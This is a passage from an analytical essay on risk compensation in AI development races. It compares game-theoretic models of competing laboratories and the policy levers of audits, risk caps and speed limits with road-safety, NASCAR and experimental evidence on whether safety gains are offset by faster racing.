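Tan adds a motive for players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Such a player gains D(π_self − π_rival) by going first, because it believes it is preventing a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. With I and D as before, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 55% and its rival's at 50% deploys for a prize of 0.91, but would want 1.82 if it trusted its rival equally. A safety method that only one side has could therefore make that side hurry, and sharing the method would remove this motive.

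Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Sharing the prize would change the payoffs, and if the loser got a quarter of it, the prize would have to be twice as large to trigger deployment.

He is also less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh about openness. Monitoring can calm a leader by showing that its rival is far behind, but near the end of a race it may show the laggard that it is about to lose, prompting it to deploy in desperation. The two accounts seem to fit different stages of a race. While companies release new models every few months, a rival can still respond to a competitor's lead, but it couldn't respond to a system that gave its owner permanent dominance.

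### How far apart racing and coordination might be

Gan's model of three competing laboratories gives illustrative numbers for the gap between racing and pacing. It covers a takeoff period that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the hazard at every later stage.

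When the laboratories race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held them all to the same share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, each would spend 0.06%, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% share. He set the effect of an early finish on a laboratory's chance of winning high enough that the laboratories would want to go that fast. The model contributes the comparison with the common rule. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, the rule would lower it to 3.8%.

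The gap arises because a racing laboratory requires a much larger safety gain to accept a delay. Under the common rule, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting the payoff later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for the later payoff, 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and 7.5 make up for a lower chance of winning.

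Gan also models a race in which every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. The racers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Under the common rule with the same safety share, it is 4.1%. Gan's formulas imply that the racers' risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%, so the increase offsets roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the safety work would otherwise have brought.

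More productive safety research has a similar effect:

| Productivity of safety research | Capability research when racing | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk after laboratories adjust | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The offset is partial in every case, and at double productivity the laboratories have reached their capability ceiling of 95%. The best common rule also allows slightly more speed as safety research improves. At 1.25 times baseline productivity, the rule raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk falls only from 5.8% to 4.9%.

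Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress encourages restraint, while in Gan's model it makes racers go faster. The difference comes from what a delay achieves. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by staying on the threshold, and when safety progress is faster, they give up less by doing so. Gan's laboratories are always in some danger, and delay reduces it by allowing more time for safety research. The more that research has already achieved, the less danger an extra month removes. Very weak safety research also encourages racing in Gan's model, since delay then achieves little. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, the laboratories race at their ceiling with an 89% chance of catastrophe.

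Gan's figures depend on the calibration. If the takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12%, laboratories would not settle on a 50% research share at any strength of competition. Laboratories in the model also fix their research shares at the start, so they can't sustain pacing as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, by threatening to respond if a rival speeds up.

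### What audits would change

The six companies that signed the White House accord committed to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety research or do it better, but the companies would then offset part of that reduction, as they do in the calculations above. A law requiring the audits would make them binding but wouldn't limit speed.

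One laboratory's promise to slow down would also achieve little. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

Gan finds that the race would also slow if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

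The analysis may undervalue audits because it treats them only as a way to get more or better safety research. An audit can also show that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, and in Trammell's model this leads an overconfident developer to hold back. If auditors told rivals how far each company had got, they would also shorten the lag that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord may not shorten that lag, because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

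### Limits on risk and limits on speed

A government trying to restrain a race could limit either the risk developers take or their speed. The choice determines what happens to later safety improvements. In the ratio contest described earlier, with two rivals and losing worth half as much as winning, the rivals' chance of survival at a combined speed of x is exp(−x/S).

| Rule | Speed at S = 10 | Risk at S = 10 | Speed at S = 20 | Risk at S = 20 |
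|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit of 10% | 1.05 | 10% | 2.11 | 10% |
| Speed limit of 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 1 | 4.9% |
| Duty to audit only | 3.33 | 28% | 6.67 | 28% |

Under the risk limit, doubling S doubles the permitted speed and the risk stays at 10%, so the extra speed the rule allows fully offsets the safety gain. Under the speed limit, the whole improvement goes toward lowering risk. An audit duty limits neither speed nor risk, so the rivals respond to the improvement just as they would without the duty.

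The speed limit looks better here, but only because safety improves. If S turned out to be 5, the speed limit would allow an 18% risk, while the risk limit would force the rivals to slow to about 0.5. But a risk limit depends on how accurately regulators estimate S. If they believed S was 20 when it was 10, they would allow a speed of 2.11 and a risk of 19%. A government could impose both limits. Risk would then never exceed 10% if regulators estimated it correctly, and raising S above about 9.5 would reduce the risk further.

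Some proposals limit risk per month instead of over the whole race. The AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% per company per month. Under such a cap, better safety methods can still lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, assuming that the danger ends when the race does. A risk of 1% a month adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months but 14% over 15.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a government could promise both a monthly limit on risk and a limit on delay. A risk limit fixes the danger and lets the schedule vary, whereas fixed rules on the use of computing power do the reverse. In his scenario, based on the same forecasts as his racing model, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without any safety research. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would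 need at least 17 of the 30 months allowed by the deadline to bring the hazard under the limit. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Because computing power grows during that year, the laboratory can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

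Slowing down does not always reduce risk, though. In Gan's scenario, a pause with safety research at its usual level reduces total risk if it begins early in the 18-month takeoff, but increases it if it begins after about month 16. By then the system that stays in use during the pause is very dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. A speed limit that takes effect only when the danger is obvious could therefore come too late.

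### From companies to states

Tan's players are states, but Fudenberg and Koh model firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The basic comparison applies to states too, since they also have to weigh a faster advance against a shared danger. Governments may even find restraint easier in one respect, because they might take account of the harm to everyone else. Firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered that harm.

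Fudenberg and Koh assume that both sides benefit when they advance together, which may not hold for hostile states. Each state might lose more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own, making b larger than a. Both would then always be worse off racing together than pacing together, even with no risk of disaster. But a state facing a rival that always raced would still want to slow down only if the hazard exceeded (1 − g)a. Hostile states could therefore have more to gain from a deal and still fail to reach one. Because of military secrecy, a state would also take longer to notice that its rival had broken away.

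The largest difference is that no authority can impose a common rule on states. A government can limit its own companies, but how long they can delay without being overtaken depends on how close foreign rivals are. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's companies stopped, its nearest rival would need about a year to catch up. When Gan limits the delay in his racing model to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% without that limit.

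## Field studies: cars, taxis and motor racing

In the models, the offset depends on things nobody has measured in an AI race, such as how much restraint the rivals still have. Driving researchers can measure the offset more directly, because they can count thousands of crashes before and after a safety device arrives. They still disagree about the results, mostly because other things changed at the same time.

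### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government made several car safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. To estimate how many lives these features had saved in practice, Peltzman worked out how road deaths had varied with income and other factors from 1947 to 1965. He used that pattern to predict how many people would have died in the following years without the rules, then compared the prediction with the actual deaths.

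The totals were close. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises his argument that the rules helped people inside cars, but more deaths among people outside them cancelled the benefit. We would expect this pattern if better-protected drivers take more risks. Pedestrians get none of the protection but face the extra danger, so many later researchers have looked for risk compensation in deaths outside the car.

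Peltzman was more cautious about the change in driving itself. In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The main weakness of his method is that the effect of any other change after 1965 that his model left out looks like an effect of the rules. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, also objects in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) that drivers could hardly see most of the new features, so they are unlikely to have changed their driving much because of them.

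Data on individual vehicles led to a very different conclusion. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) analysed 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, allowing for each vehicle's type and age. The federal standards were associated with far fewer occupant deaths per mile, and with somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. They saved an estimated total of about 37,000 lives. However, regulated cars were also newer, and their drivers may have differed from other drivers in ways the records don't capture.

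Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers still thought the standards had saved no lives. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that nearly all the tests up to then were indirect. Some researchers had noticed that engineers predicted larger gains than economists could find, and others had noticed that people outside cars were in more danger when cars became safer. Risk compensation could explain either pattern, but the first could also be explained by engineers being too optimistic.

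Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) agree that most tests had found an offset and that most used totals for whole populations. Their study of airbags and antilock brakes used data on individual drivers. They found that careful drivers were more likely to have the devices, but the devices did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make quicker trips.

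### The Munich taxis

Antilock brakes also provided the best-known evidence for Wilde's thermostat theory. They keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, which makes the car easier to control and usually shortens the stopping distance. Evans describes successful track tests and a German estimate that fitting the brakes to every car could prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. But German insurers found that cars with antilock brakes tended to crash more often than similar cars without them. This is weak evidence, because riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes.

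A trial in Munich avoided this problem by assigning taxi drivers at random to cars with or without antilock brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial as a test of risk homeostasis, which predicts that the brakes would have no lasting effect on accidents. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

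Evans reports that taxis with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change in the number of crashes. Their drivers seem to have taken more risk on snow and ice than the brakes justified. But the crashes this caused were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans thinks the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than engineers would have expected.

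The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions. Both look more like a false sense of security than a deliberate choice to give up safety for speed.

Random assignment makes the trial stronger evidence than most road studies, but it covered only one group of professional drivers in one city. It also can't show that the true effect on crashes was zero. Even taxi drivers have few severe crashes, so a trial of this kind could easily miss a 10% fall in them.

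### The case against homeostasis

Evans tested Wilde's prediction of a nearly full offset by collecting studies of many changes to roads and vehicles. He compared the safety gain engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour with the actual gain. He thought most of the evidence too uncertain for exact values, so he sorted the studies into broad groups. The 74% below follows from the times he gives.

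| Change | What happened | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Side-guard beams in car doors | Most drivers did not know about them | about none |
| Compulsory seat belts | No clear change in driving | about none |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster, but with a larger safety margin than drivers on ordinary tyres | partial |
| Stronger acceleration, tested on private roads | Drivers used 0.37 of the extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin to cross in front of an oncoming car later | 74% |
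| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing | more than full |

The result for painted crossings comes from a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but not enough to explain the difference. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe, while drivers took no more care than before.

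These varied results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which the offset is always nearly full. Evans also points out that the death rate per mile in the United States was more than nine times as high on some rural roads as on urban motorways, and more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could remove differences this large.

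Wilde could reply that people accepted more risk in 1921 than in 1988, but nobody can check this without a way to measure their target level of risk. The differences between roads are harder for him to explain, since the same people drive on both kinds. Drivers presumably know that junctions are dangerous, but Evans says they can't make a junction as safe as an open road, just as a pilot can't make landing as safe as cruising.

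Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 is better evidence for Wilde. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and deaths returned to their earlier level within two years. Wilde argues, in a debate published as *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, that drivers at first overestimated the danger and took extra care, then relaxed as they learned the roads were safer than they had thought.

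That is probably correct, and it shows that drivers respond to the risk they perceive. But accidents would have returned to roughly their old level under almost any theory, including those without a fixed target, because driving was about as dangerous as before the switch once people had got used to the other side of the road.

In Evans's examples, drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, grip or headlights, usually by using part of the improvement to go faster or follow more closely. He found no measurable response to changes they cannot see. Drivers also respond little to equipment that makes a crash less harmful but no less likely, even when they know about it. He thinks this is because death in a crash seems too remote to affect everyday driving, whereas a likely $20 fine does affect how fast people go. He agrees that people would drive with great care if their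 car were loaded with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact.

### Seat-belt laws and automatic braking

Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt, so seat belts can be used to test the claim about protective equipment. The strongest early evidence comes from *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003), which used data for every American state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first state law in December 1984, and almost all the other states followed at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not, while accounting for national trends and lasting differences between states. Peltzman had only a single before-and-after comparison for the whole country.

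Cohen and Einav also had figures for how many people wore belts. A simple comparison of belt use with deaths is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts seem to cause the danger. They therefore looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had produced. Without this correction, they reproduced some earlier findings that belts endangered people outside the car, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they applied it.

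Belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the government estimated 5,536. Part of that gap could be due to belted drivers crashing more often but hurting only themselves or their passengers. It could also be that the laws mainly persuaded people who were unlikely to crash anyway. Data on deaths outside the car can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and with only about 5,000 such deaths a year nationwide, a modest increase could also have gone undetected.

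Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data through 2019 and newer statistical methods for laws that take effect at different times. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. In the main estimates, deaths among people outside the car again did not change measurably.

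A few of their additional checks gave a different answer. When they gave more weight to larger states, three of four estimates linked stricter enforcement of an existing belt law with more deaths among people outside the car, as risk compensation would predict. The evidence is therefore against a large offset from seat belts but doesn't rule out a small one.

Driver-assistance systems offer a newer test, but researchers have not yet measured an offset for them as carefully. UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, cites American insurance studies from 2020, 2021 and 2025 which found that cars with automatic emergency braking had considerably fewer claims, regardless of manufacturer. This makes a full offset unlikely. A partial offset is still possible, because the studies compare claims and don't show how people drove.

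Emergency braking also activates so rarely that drivers may forget about it, and Evans thinks people respond least to equipment they don't notice. Someone demonstrating it may behave differently. Evans writes that he was never in more danger of a rear-end collision than as a passenger in a car used to demonstrate an experimental radar brake designed to prevent such collisions.

### More crashes and fewer injuries in NASCAR

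Racing drivers know their equipment well and compete directly with one another. NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, also provides unusually clean data because the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and officials usually postpone races in bad weather. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Russell Sobel said that he and his co-author could in effect watch the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

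Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, measured recklessness by counting accidents and cautions, which are periods when officials slow the whole field after an incident. According to Building Speed, their data cover the 1972 to 1993 seasons. When cars became 10% safer, reckless driving increased by about 2%. Injuries still fell because the extra accidents only partly offset the better protection.

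Suppose a safer car reduces the chance of injury in each accident by 10%, but accidents increase by 2%. Injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02, or 91.8% of their old level. That is a drop of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents offset about 18% of the safety gain.

Sobel and Nesbit looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty and Bobby Allison, and found that they too had more accidents as their cars became safer. This makes it less likely that the extra accidents came from a new generation of wilder drivers. But racing also changed in other ways over those two decades, and accident counts can't show why a driver made a particular move.

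In *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), Pope and Tollison studied a single rule rather than gradual improvement. According to *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison found strong evidence that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews.

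Any judgment of the offset should include the harm to bystanders. In Sobel and Nesbit's data, riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain for drivers, so they ended up safer. But a driver's neck restraint doesn't protect a mechanic in the pit lane, who faces only the added danger from accidents. Peltzman thought much the same had happened to pedestrians. If a study counted only drivers' injuries, both cases would look like successes.

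The main weakness of Pope and Tollison's test is that NASCAR changed more than the restraint. After Dale Earnhardt, the sport's biggest star, died in a crash at Daytona in 2001, NASCAR also introduced cushioned walls and stronger seats. The combined result resembles Sobel and Nesbit's finding. ABC News, in *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006), reported that accidents had become more common and injuries rarer over the following five years, and that about 3,000 crashes had killed nobody in competition. Econlib quotes Geoff Smith, the president of one racing team, complaining of an "undeserved complacency" among drivers.

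In Jayski's *Study* (2007), Todd Nesbit expected the next safety improvement, a redesigned vehicle called the Car of Tomorrow, to raise the crash rate even after drivers had learned to handle it, but not by enough to increase total injuries. Excluding the learning period was sensible because drivers may crash an unfamiliar car more often without choosing to take more risk.

Formula One may have had a much larger offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means a full offset. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Evans found almost the opposite on ordinary roads, where protection that works only after a crash has begun seems to have little effect on how people drive.

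### Why racing drivers might compensate more

Studies of protective equipment suggest that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers. Ordinary drivers show little or no offset with seat belts, while racing drivers show a partial offset in NASCAR and a full one in Formula One. Ordinary drivers in the acceleration experiment did use up 74% of their extra safety margin, compared with an offset of only about 18% in NASCAR. But this is a less fair test of whether rivalry matters, because stronger acceleration helps a driver to avoid a crash, whereas much of the racing equipment protects people during one.

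Racing drivers have better reasons than ordinary drivers to trade safety for speed. According to Trammell, a little extra speed can win a race, and Evans likewise says that a racing driver gains enormously from going just a little faster. Ordinary drivers often gain almost nothing. Evans doubts that people who stroll to their cars after work weigh a few saved seconds against the risk of death, and he cites a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30% of car occupants were just driving around to keep cool.

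Racing is also much deadlier than ordinary driving, with drivers in the Indianapolis 500 having died at about 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary American drivers. Evans estimates that an ordinary driver crashes about once every twelve years, and says that most people don't feel at risk because they think only other drivers crash. A device that makes crashes survivable therefore removes a fear that racers feel every week but commuters rarely have.

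Spectators add to the incentive to take risks. *The demand for aggressive behavior in American stock car racing* (2011) finds that aggressive driving, including the accidents it often causes, is a very important reason people watch NASCAR on television. Building Speed notes that more crashes with fewer injuries could suit fans who enjoy wrecks but don't want anyone hurt. If the drivers survive, the sport's owners may therefore have little reason to discourage the extra risk-taking.

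These studies compare safer cars with less safe ones but don't compare close contests with one-sided ones, so they can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of greater danger, better knowledge of the equipment, or a taste for risk among people who choose to race.

The NASCAR offset is also well short of the full offset in the two-rival model described earlier. One likely reason is that a driver who crashes usually loses the race, and may wreck an expensive car, however well the equipment protects him. Drivers therefore still have a good reason to hold back, even when safer cars make them less afraid of injury.

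### What is different about an AI race

Nobody could repeat these studies for an AI catastrophe. Sobel and Nesbit had accidents to count in every season, and Cohen and Einav could compare tens of thousands of deaths a year across 51 jurisdictions. If a single disaster could end an AI race, researchers would have no disasters to count until it was too late to use the results. They can count smaller AI accidents, but companies might respond differently to a method that prevents small accidents than to one that makes a catastrophe less likely.

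Drivers and race organisers can also correct their mistakes after a crash, which may be impossible after an AI catastrophe. After its best-known driver died in a crash, for example, NASCAR rebuilt its walls and seats and continued racing the next season.

Long periods without an accident can make the problem worse. Evans describes a theory by the psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala, in which drivers aim for no risk. Each time a driver takes a bend without trouble, the speed seems safe, so the next attempt may be slightly faster, and the driver feels no added danger until the car leaves the road. Summala recommends enforced speed limits because finding the safe speed by trial and error is too dangerous. AI developers could fall into the same pattern, with each harmless release making a more capable one seem acceptable. But speed limits on bends are based on earlier crashes, and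 a regulator trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe would have no comparable record.

Racing also has an organiser with power over every competitor. NASCAR can require the same safety restraint in every car, slow the field after an accident and postpone a race when it rains. A government might have some of this power over companies in its own country, but no organiser has it over rival states.

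AI developers may respond to better safety methods more strongly than drivers do, or less strongly. Many AI safety methods are meant to make a catastrophe less likely, not easier to survive, so they resemble brakes more than seat belts. Developers also know which methods they have installed. Evans's evidence suggests that both facts would lead to a larger response than most drivers show to protective equipment. But a catastrophe that has never happened may seem as remote to a developer as a fatal crash does to a commuter. In that case, the developer would have little caution to give up.

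## Experiments: people playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a simple race game in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han varied only the danger, whereas in motor racing much else changed along with the safety equipment.

Each participant played a company competing online against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which took them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

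The winner, or each player in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

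The maximum risk greatly affected what players could expect to earn. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each has 68 units before any setback, but can expect to keep only 27.2 at a 60% maximum risk and 6.8 at 90%. A player who chose Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards would lose to an opponent who always chose Unsafe, but would keep 16.6 units. Against that opponent, a player can therefore expect to keep more by tying than by losing when the maximum risk is 60%, but less when it is 90%.

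### Greater danger did not make players more careful

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Instead, players chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate in both cases, 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. These rates exclude the first round and come from 2,888 decisions by 338 people across all three groups.

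The second registered prediction also failed. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers recruited the 10% group later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The differences from the other two groups are barely statistically significant in simple tests, and not significant in a regression that accounts for players' backgrounds and for the influence that members of a pair have on each other. The groups also had different shares of South Africans: 69% in the 10% group, 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The lower danger may have made people somewhat bolder, but the experiment can't establish that.

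### The rival's last move and falling behind

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The most consistent was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In their fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607, which means that a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 that narrowly misses statistical significance.

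People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it in later rounds, but the coefficient of 0.217 is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the coefficient for being one step further ahead is −0.296, so each step ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. It also doesn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. For them, the relevant coefficients add up to about +0.2, so those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

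The rules gave trailing players another reason to choose Unsafe. A player who expected to lose earned more each round by choosing it and would never face the setback.

According to Fernández Domingos and Han, earlier contest experiments also suggest that people often take more risk when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the results vary with the rules, gender and earlier wins or losses. For example, a player who is ten points behind with one turn left will certainly lose by playing safe. A coin flip between gaining and losing fifteen points gives that player an even chance of winning, and losing by more is no worse. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* deploys early for much the same reason.

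These patterns concern who takes risks and don't show how people respond when the risks fall. But copying could make risk compensation larger in a race. If one developer sped up because of a safety improvement, its rival might follow, even if the improvement alone would not have changed the rival's behaviour.

### How much of a safety gain would players keep?

The experiment can also test risk compensation, although Fernández Domingos and Han don't present it that way. Suppose a safety method cuts the maximum risk from 90% to 60%. If people choose Unsafe 60% of the time in both cases, a winner's risk of a setback falls from 54% to 36%, and players keep the whole safety gain. At the rates at which players chose Unsafe in the experiment, the risk falls from 51% to 33%, so they didn't offset any of the gain by taking more risk. To offset all of it, players facing the 60% maximum risk would have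 had to choose Unsafe about 85% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most, and it predicted very different behavior. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that its main version predicts Unsafe play 98.0% of the time at a 60% maximum risk and 1.9% at 90%. If people played that way, cutting the maximum from 90% to 60% would raise the risk of a setback from about 2% to about 59%. The model comes close to the human data only when its players choose much more randomly. At least in this game, people did not abandon restraint when the danger fell, whereas players in some race models do.

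The experiment could still have missed a modest offset. A rough calculation from the paper's effect sizes suggests that it might not have detected a true rate of Unsafe play about five percentage points higher at 60% than at 90%. That difference would offset nearly a fifth of the safety gain, about the same share as in Sobel and Nesbit's study of NASCAR.

The 10% group is less useful for this purpose. Even players who always choose Unsafe face only a 10% risk there, so most of the gain from cutting the risk to 10% would remain however they behaved.

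These results are weak evidence about how people would act in a race that risked catastrophe. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and losing the race was a sure way to avoid it. In a race with a shared danger, each side would also have to worry about its rival's recklessness, and losing would offer no protection. The stakes were also small, since participants received £2 for taking part and the prize was worth another £2.

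Each person in the experiment played at only one level of maximum risk, so nobody who held back later learned that a safety improvement had reduced the danger.

### Seat belts and helmets

The psychologist Scott Geller argues in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that comparing separate groups tests risk compensation only indirectly. He says researchers should compare the same people under different conditions, because the theory is about how a person's behaviour changes.

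In 1987, Geller and Fredrick Streff built a clay go-kart track about 100 metres around to study how people drove with and without a seat belt. In *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, Streff compared separate groups of drivers and found no risk compensation. By Geller's reasoning, such a result can't settle whether risk compensation occurs, and neither can the result of the AI race experiment.

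People may also compensate for added safety only if they have a way to take more risk. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that some studies find little compensation because participants have no way to cancel the change in risk within the task. In their driving simulation, participants could cancel it by driving differently, and on some measures they more than made up for the change. Players in the AI race could also have cancelled the cut from 90% to 60% by choosing Unsafe more often, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain why they kept the added safety.

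Cycling experiments suggest that people's response to safety equipment depends on whether they are used to it. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes earlier research on people riding down a steep hill. Those who normally wore a helmet took fewer risks without one, but those who didn't normally wear one took no more risks when they put one on. If developers respond similarly, a new safety method might have little effect on their behaviour until they come to rely on it.

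Gamble and Walker tested whether wearing a helmet would make people bolder even when it couldn't protect them. They told 80 people that the experiment tracked eye movements, and had each person wear the equipment on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but the balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps and destroy the earnings from that round. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40.4 pumps and people in caps averaged 31.1.

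This wasn't risk compensation in the usual sense, because a helmet offers no protection from a burst balloon. Gamble and Walker think the helmet may have made people think of safety without realizing it, and made them more willing to take risks in general. If every bursting point is equally likely, the best strategy is to stop at about 64 pumps, so the extra risk-taking brought the people in helmets closer to it.

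The finding would matter for AI if protection against one danger made developers take more risks with others, but it is uncertain. Radun and Lajunen point out in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* that the experimenters knew what they were testing and spent a good deal of time with each participant, so they could have unintentionally passed on their expectations. If the participants were students at the same university, they might also have known about its widely publicised helmet research.

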